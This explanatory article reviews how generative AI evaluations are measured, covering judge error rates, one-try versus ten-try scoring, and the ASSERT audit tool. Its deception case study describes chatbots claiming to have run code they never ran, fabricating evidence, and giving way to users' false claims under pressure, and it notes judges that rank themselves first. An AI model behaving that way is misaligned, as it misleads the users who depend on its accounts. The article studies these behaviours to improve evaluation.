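They explain the first condition with a medical analogy. Nobody would judge two treatments by comparing three-year survival under one with two-year survival under the other, and adding more patients would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

This mistake can be harder to see in AI evaluations. Suppose a maths tutor has a 20% chance of answering any question correctly on each try. If it gets ten independent tries and the evaluator counts the question as solved when at least one is right, the expected score is 1 − (1 − 0.2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 20% is the relevant figure for a student who asks once and trusts the answer. The 89% is relevant only if someone can tell which of the ten answers is right.

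The one-try score doesn't determine the ten-try score, either. A second tutor might always solve the same fifth of the questions and never solve the rest, so it would score 20% on both one try and ten. The two tutors tie on the one-try score but are 69 points apart on the ten-try score, so an evaluator has to decide which target matters before saying which tutor is better. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies sometimes compared a one-try rate for one method with an at-least-once rate for another, and often didn't define their rates clearly enough for readers to notice.

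The second condition can fail even when both evaluations use the same judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But one system scores 0.46 on average and the other 0.60, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The table below adds the error rates these figures imply and shows what happens when an evaluator tries to correct the scores.

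| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Average observed score | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corrected with the average of both systems' error rates | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Collecting more responses would only make the false difference look more certain. Correcting both scores with the same average error rates widens the gap from 14 points to 23. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system. They cite a case in which two judges often mistook safe replies from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones but rarely made this error with other models.

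Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines how badly corrections can fail when they use shared error rates. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect when the judge is weak. Fiedler tested this by comparing the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. On the biology questions, one judge had a TPR − FPR of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, little better than guessing. On one subject, using shared error rates reversed the result, favouring the less accurate model with high confidence.

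Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, the difference between models, and the uncertainty in that difference. Sharing then saves much less, because an evaluator needs human labels for every model to check whether sharing is safe.

### Revising the plan

Many of these problems appear only after the first results come in, and the team can then revise its earlier choices. If the estimate varies too much, for example, the team could use a lightweight classifier to sort logged queries into those that concern social groups and those that don't, then sample each set separately. If it drew about 325 responses from the first set and 1,675 from the second and reweighted the results, the standard error would fall from 0.12 to about 0.08 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 4,300 responses to be as precise.

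Revising one element may require changing another. Suppose the team finds that many false alarms are responses that quote a stereotype to criticize or explain it. The team can add counterexamples to the annotation guidelines, but they won't help much if the judge sees only the response and not the user's query. In that case, the team has to redefine the instance to include the query, and relabel the earlier responses if it wants to compare old results with new ones.

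Changing the instance or the target parameter changes what is being measured, so a different result doesn't necessarily indicate an error. A new sampling design, however, should affect only the precision of the estimate. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest checks this when it updates the risk model that guides its sampling. It runs the measurement with both the old and new risk scores and confirms that the two estimates agree within their statistical uncertainty.

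## An audit built on the framework, and what the framework leaves undecided

Evaluators can trace the effect of a revision only if they recorded their original choices. In June 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), an open-source tool that runs an audit from a written record of such choices. *ASSERT*, the paper describing the tool, followed in August. It takes its structure from the 2024 framework, and eight of its fourteen authors co-wrote the 2024 paper.

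### From a broad concern to a percentage

An evaluator gives ASSERT a plain description of a behaviour and of the product. A language model then drafts a concept specification, much as in Agarwal and colleagues' work on AI-assisted systematization. The draft lists observable patterns and marks each as acceptable or problematic. The evaluator edits it before measurement begins.

The paper's main case study concerns deception in conversation. The researchers define this as a misrepresentation that could change what a user understands or decides, judged against documents, tool outputs and other facts supplied for the audit. Under this definition, a chatbot deceives a user if it claims to have run code it didn't run, or if it says a plan has approval but omits that the approval depends on a safety review. The definition excludes intent because auditors can't determine it from a transcript. An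 honest mistake can therefore count as deception, and anyone who thinks deception requires intent will object to the result, however well the rest of the audit works.

The scoring rubric also specifies the evidence a judge needs before marking a failure. Six of its ten criteria describe behaviour that should never appear, such as fabricating evidence or endorsing a user's unsupported claim. The other four describe behaviour that should appear when the situation calls for it, such as admitting uncertainty. The rubric drops some distinctions. For example, one criterion covers both inventing a source and misdescribing a real one, because a transcript rarely shows which the chatbot did.

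The researchers crossed the six bad behaviours with four situations, in which the user relies on the answer, states something false, challenges a contradiction or asks for an official-style explanation. Five scenarios for each combination gave 120 test cases. A language model plays the user in each scenario for up to six turns, and a judge, also a language model, reads the whole transcript. For each criterion, the judge decides whether it applies and, if so, whether the chatbot complied. A single failure makes the whole conversation non-compliant, and the reported rate is the share of conversations that comply.

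This all-or-nothing rule makes the rate depend on how many criteria the evaluator divides the rubric into. If a judge wrongly finds a failure on a fraction α of criteria, and its errors are independent, a faultless conversation fails with probability 1 − (1 − α)<sup>k</sup>. Here k is the number of criteria that apply. With α at 2%, a perfectly honest chatbot would score about 90% on five criteria and 82% on ten. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

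### The deception study

In the baseline audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the system under test and xAI's Grok 4.3 played the user. GPT-5.5 had also drafted the rubric, which the researchers edited, and it served as the judge. The audit found 82% compliance. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| What changed | Compliance rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (baseline) | 82% |
| Same judge scored the same transcripts again, five times | 81–83% |
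| Same scenarios produced new conversations, three times | 82–87% |
| GPT-5.5 replaced Grok 4.3 as the simulated user | Above 90% |
| Three different judges scored identical transcripts | 80–95% |
| Judge required weaker or stronger evidence of a failure | About 80% to above 90% |
| Researchers split the baseline results by situation | 77–87% |

The researchers treat the 82% to 87% range as noise, but three reruns of the same 120 scenarios are a weak basis for estimating noise, and new scenarios could produce more variation. The split by situation is also weak evidence, because each situation has only about 30 conversations and the gap between 77% and 87% amounts to roughly three of them.

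The differences between judges are much harder to attribute to chance, because all three judges read the same 120 transcripts. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 flagged 24 of them and Grok 4.3 flagged six. Even judges with similar totals disagreed about individual cases. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave rates of 82% and 80%, but of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only ten. Opus 4.7 more often objected to mild concessions under pressure, and GPT-5.5 to literal factual lapses. When asked for one overall verdict instead of ten separate ones, both reported 84% but still disagreed on 20 conversations.

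The researchers also ran Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 through the same scenarios and had all three judges score all three systems, with these compliance rates:

| Judge | GPT-5.5 under test | Opus 4.7 under test | Grok 4.3 under test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 comes first, second or last depending on the judge. Opus 4.7 beats Grok 4.3 under every judge, but by only two points when Grok 4.3 is the judge. Two of the judges rank themselves first, which looks like favouritism, but a model's answers and judgments could also reflect the same idea of what counts as deceptive. The study can't separate these explanations.

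Newer models have replaced all three, so the table is little help in choosing a chatbot today. It is still useful as evidence that the choice of judge can determine which system looks most honest and what looks wrong with a system. All three systems did worst on materially false claims when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but on giving way to pressure over several turns when Grok 4.3 was. A developer relying on either judge alone could fix the wrong fault.

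Results for some other concepts varied less. For a system's inferences about users' sensitive attributes, changing the judge, scoring rule or type of prompt never moved the overall rate by more than about six points.

### Finding the source of a difference

A written specification helps a reader find out why two results differ. Someone who saw only the rates of 80% and 95% might conclude that GPT-5.5 had improved between audits. The specifications would show that only the judge had changed.

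The study compares the judges with one another and not with human labels, so it can't show which judge was right or provide error rates for correcting the scores. Human labels would help only if people could agree on whether, say, a mild concession under pressure is deceptive. The researchers expect the judges to agree more under a more prescriptive rubric, but note that this agreement would reflect the choices written into the rubric.

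They advise distrusting a gap between two systems if it is smaller than the shifts caused by reasonable changes in method. This is sensible, but evaluators have a lot of freedom to decide what is reasonable. Leaving out Grok 4.3 as a judge, for example, would shrink the range for GPT-5.5 from 15 points to two. A specification names the judge behind a published rate but doesn't show whether the evaluator tried another judge and dropped the result.

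### A population of simulated conversations

ASSERT's 82% is the share of deception-free conversations among those its test design generates, not among GPT-5.5's ordinary conversations. The scenarios deliberately create opportunities to deceive, and each combination of behaviour and situation appears equally often, which is unlikely in real use. Running 12,000 conversations instead of 120 would give a more precise rate for the same artificial population. In a test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, the rate differed by more than 30 points between worst-case prompting and a more natural mix.

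The choice of simulated user also makes the results ambiguous. Compliance rose above 90% when GPT-5.5 replaced Grok 4.3 in that role. The chatbot may have behaved better, or the new simulated user may have given it fewer chances to fail.

In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose observing real people instead. They complain that a figure such as an 11% "hallucination rate" seldom comes with an explanation of what the 11% is a share of, or whose use it describes. The 2024 template covers much the same questions. Their project, FRAME, would have large remote panels carry out tasks with commercial AI systems and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. That would remove the simulated user, though people doing assigned tasks may still behave differently from ordinary customers. The white paper sets out a plan and has no trial results yet.

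### What the 2024 paper leaves to others

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework sets out what evaluators should do but not how to do it. They say a major limitation is that it doesn't help people choose a measurement task, interpret the result or decide what to do about it. The ChatSearch team could complete every cell of the grid, estimate the prevalence of stereotyping at 0.3%, and still not know whether that rate is acceptable, whether to delay a release, or whether they should have measured bad medical advice instead. Revising earlier choices may expose a badly chosen task, but they concede that this falls well short of solving the problem.

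The Microsoft group has since done the most to fill the first gap, with its worked example of demeaning text, its work on AI-assisted systematization, and ASSERT. Researchers elsewhere have worked on other parts.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, argue that the Microsoft papers lack specific guidance on how to define a concept validly. That criticism fits the four-page paper better than the longer one by Wallach and colleagues. Their own proposal, published in July 2025, breaks unfairness into three parts: the benefit or harm at stake, the *morally decisive* factors that can justify treating people differently, and the *morally arbitrary* factors that cannot. A system is fair if

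F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d),

where F is the distribution of the benefit or harm b, d is the level of the decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary ones. If qualifications are decisive and sex is arbitrary, equally qualified men and women should have the same chance of getting good career advice from ChatSearch.

The formula can't settle every question, including when a user's disability is relevant. It may be relevant if the user asks which jobs suit someone who can't stand for long, and irrelevant if the user asks what salary to request. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari leave such decisions to people who know the setting, but their structure requires evaluators to state what they decided, so critics have something definite to challenge.

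Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University put the framework to more practical use in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*. They turn the original framework's population, concept and instance into a form with eight fields. Domain experts help fill in the form, and a language model uses it to write test prompts. The September paper tries this with social workers in American schools who ask chatbots for questions to discuss with teachers.

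Six of the social workers compared prompts written from the form with prompts that a model wrote from a short description and a few examples. Five preferred those written from the form. They found the incidents in both sets believable, but they would not ask a chatbot about some of the simpler ones, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack bag. The relevant population was situations in which a social worker would ask for help, which is much narrower than everything that happens in a classroom.

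An automated analysis supports the 2024 paper's claim that populations deserve as much attention as concepts. Filling in the field for intended users improved the realism of the prompts' content by about 12% on average, more than any other field, although it was one of the shortest to fill in. Realism was measured as similarity to a small set of examples written by social workers, so the result depends on how typical those examples were. The prompts written from the form also covered only 23% of the possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations, compared with 16% for the other set. Such a benchmark may resemble real use more closely than ASSERT's scenarios do, but it isn't a random sample from which to estimate prevalence.

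In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (May 2026), which does not cite the 2024 framework, Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that evaluations should track what happens to people who use AI instead of the quality of its output. They review 28 deployment cases, some involving older predictive systems. One hospital model for detecting sepsis missed 67% of cases despite doing well in internal tests. In another case, a healthcare algorithm predicted insurers' costs instead of patients' needs, and too few Black patients were enrolled for care. Even a careful measurement of the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

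They define utility as the change in a person's capabilities:

U = C<sub>after</sub> − C<sub>before</sub>.

C is a list of measures, such as decision quality and how well someone performs later without AI. In Mondal and Bhardwaj's invented example, a coding assistant scores well on a standard benchmark and helps senior engineers, but weakens junior engineers' skills. A before-and-after comparison could miss this, since junior engineers usually improve with experience anyway. They therefore also want to compare people working with and without AI. This would be slow and expensive, so they suggest using simulated users to speed it up, but only after checking them against data from real deployments.

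This proposal fits the 2024 template. An evaluator could measure the average change (amount) in unassisted coding skill (concept) among engineers (instances) at a particular company (population). The disagreement is over which task to choose, and the framework gives no guidance on that.

### In what sense it is a standard

Chouldechova and colleagues call the framework a shared standard because it gives people a common way to understand, question and compare evaluations. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is a standard in the stricter sense that it supports formal certification. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products certified under it.

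The 2024 paper doesn't prescribe a reporting form. It says that fully defining a complex concept or describing a complex sampling design could take several pages, but it gives no test for when either is complete. One team could therefore define stereotyping in a sentence and another in ten pages, and both could claim to follow the framework. ASSERT's specification file comes closer to a reporting form because it records the settings needed to run an audit. But it is specific to one tool, and an evaluator can fill it in completely and still choose a poor judge.

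The clearest evidence that the framework is being used comes from within Microsoft. The transparency report says the company bases its approach to developing automated evaluations on the Sociotechnical Alignment Center's measurement framework, and that ASSERT builds on it. The supporting note cites Wallach and colleagues' longer paper and several later ones, but not the four-page paper from 2024. The passage doesn't give the number of product evaluations that use the framework.

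Microsoft also makes a stronger claim for ASSERT than the tool's developers do. Its report says ASSERT helps turn written requirements into "valid, executable evaluations", whereas the developers write that transparency about measurement choices is necessary but not sufficient. According to the report, customers can run ASSERT repeatedly on live AI agents to detect deterioration, and outside auditors can rerun the tests to verify results. Given the deception study, a drop from 87% to 82% could be noise, and an auditor who reproduced the 82% with the same judge would confirm only that the procedure gives consistent results.

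There is much less evidence that standards bodies have adopted the framework. The Carnegie Mellon benchmark project received part of its funding from a research centre that the university runs with NIST, the US government's standards agency. Its authors state that their conclusions do not reflect their funders' views, so the grant is not an endorsement by NIST. Microsoft also helped develop the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and contributes to benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, but this does not mean that ISO, IEC or MLCommons has adopted the framework.
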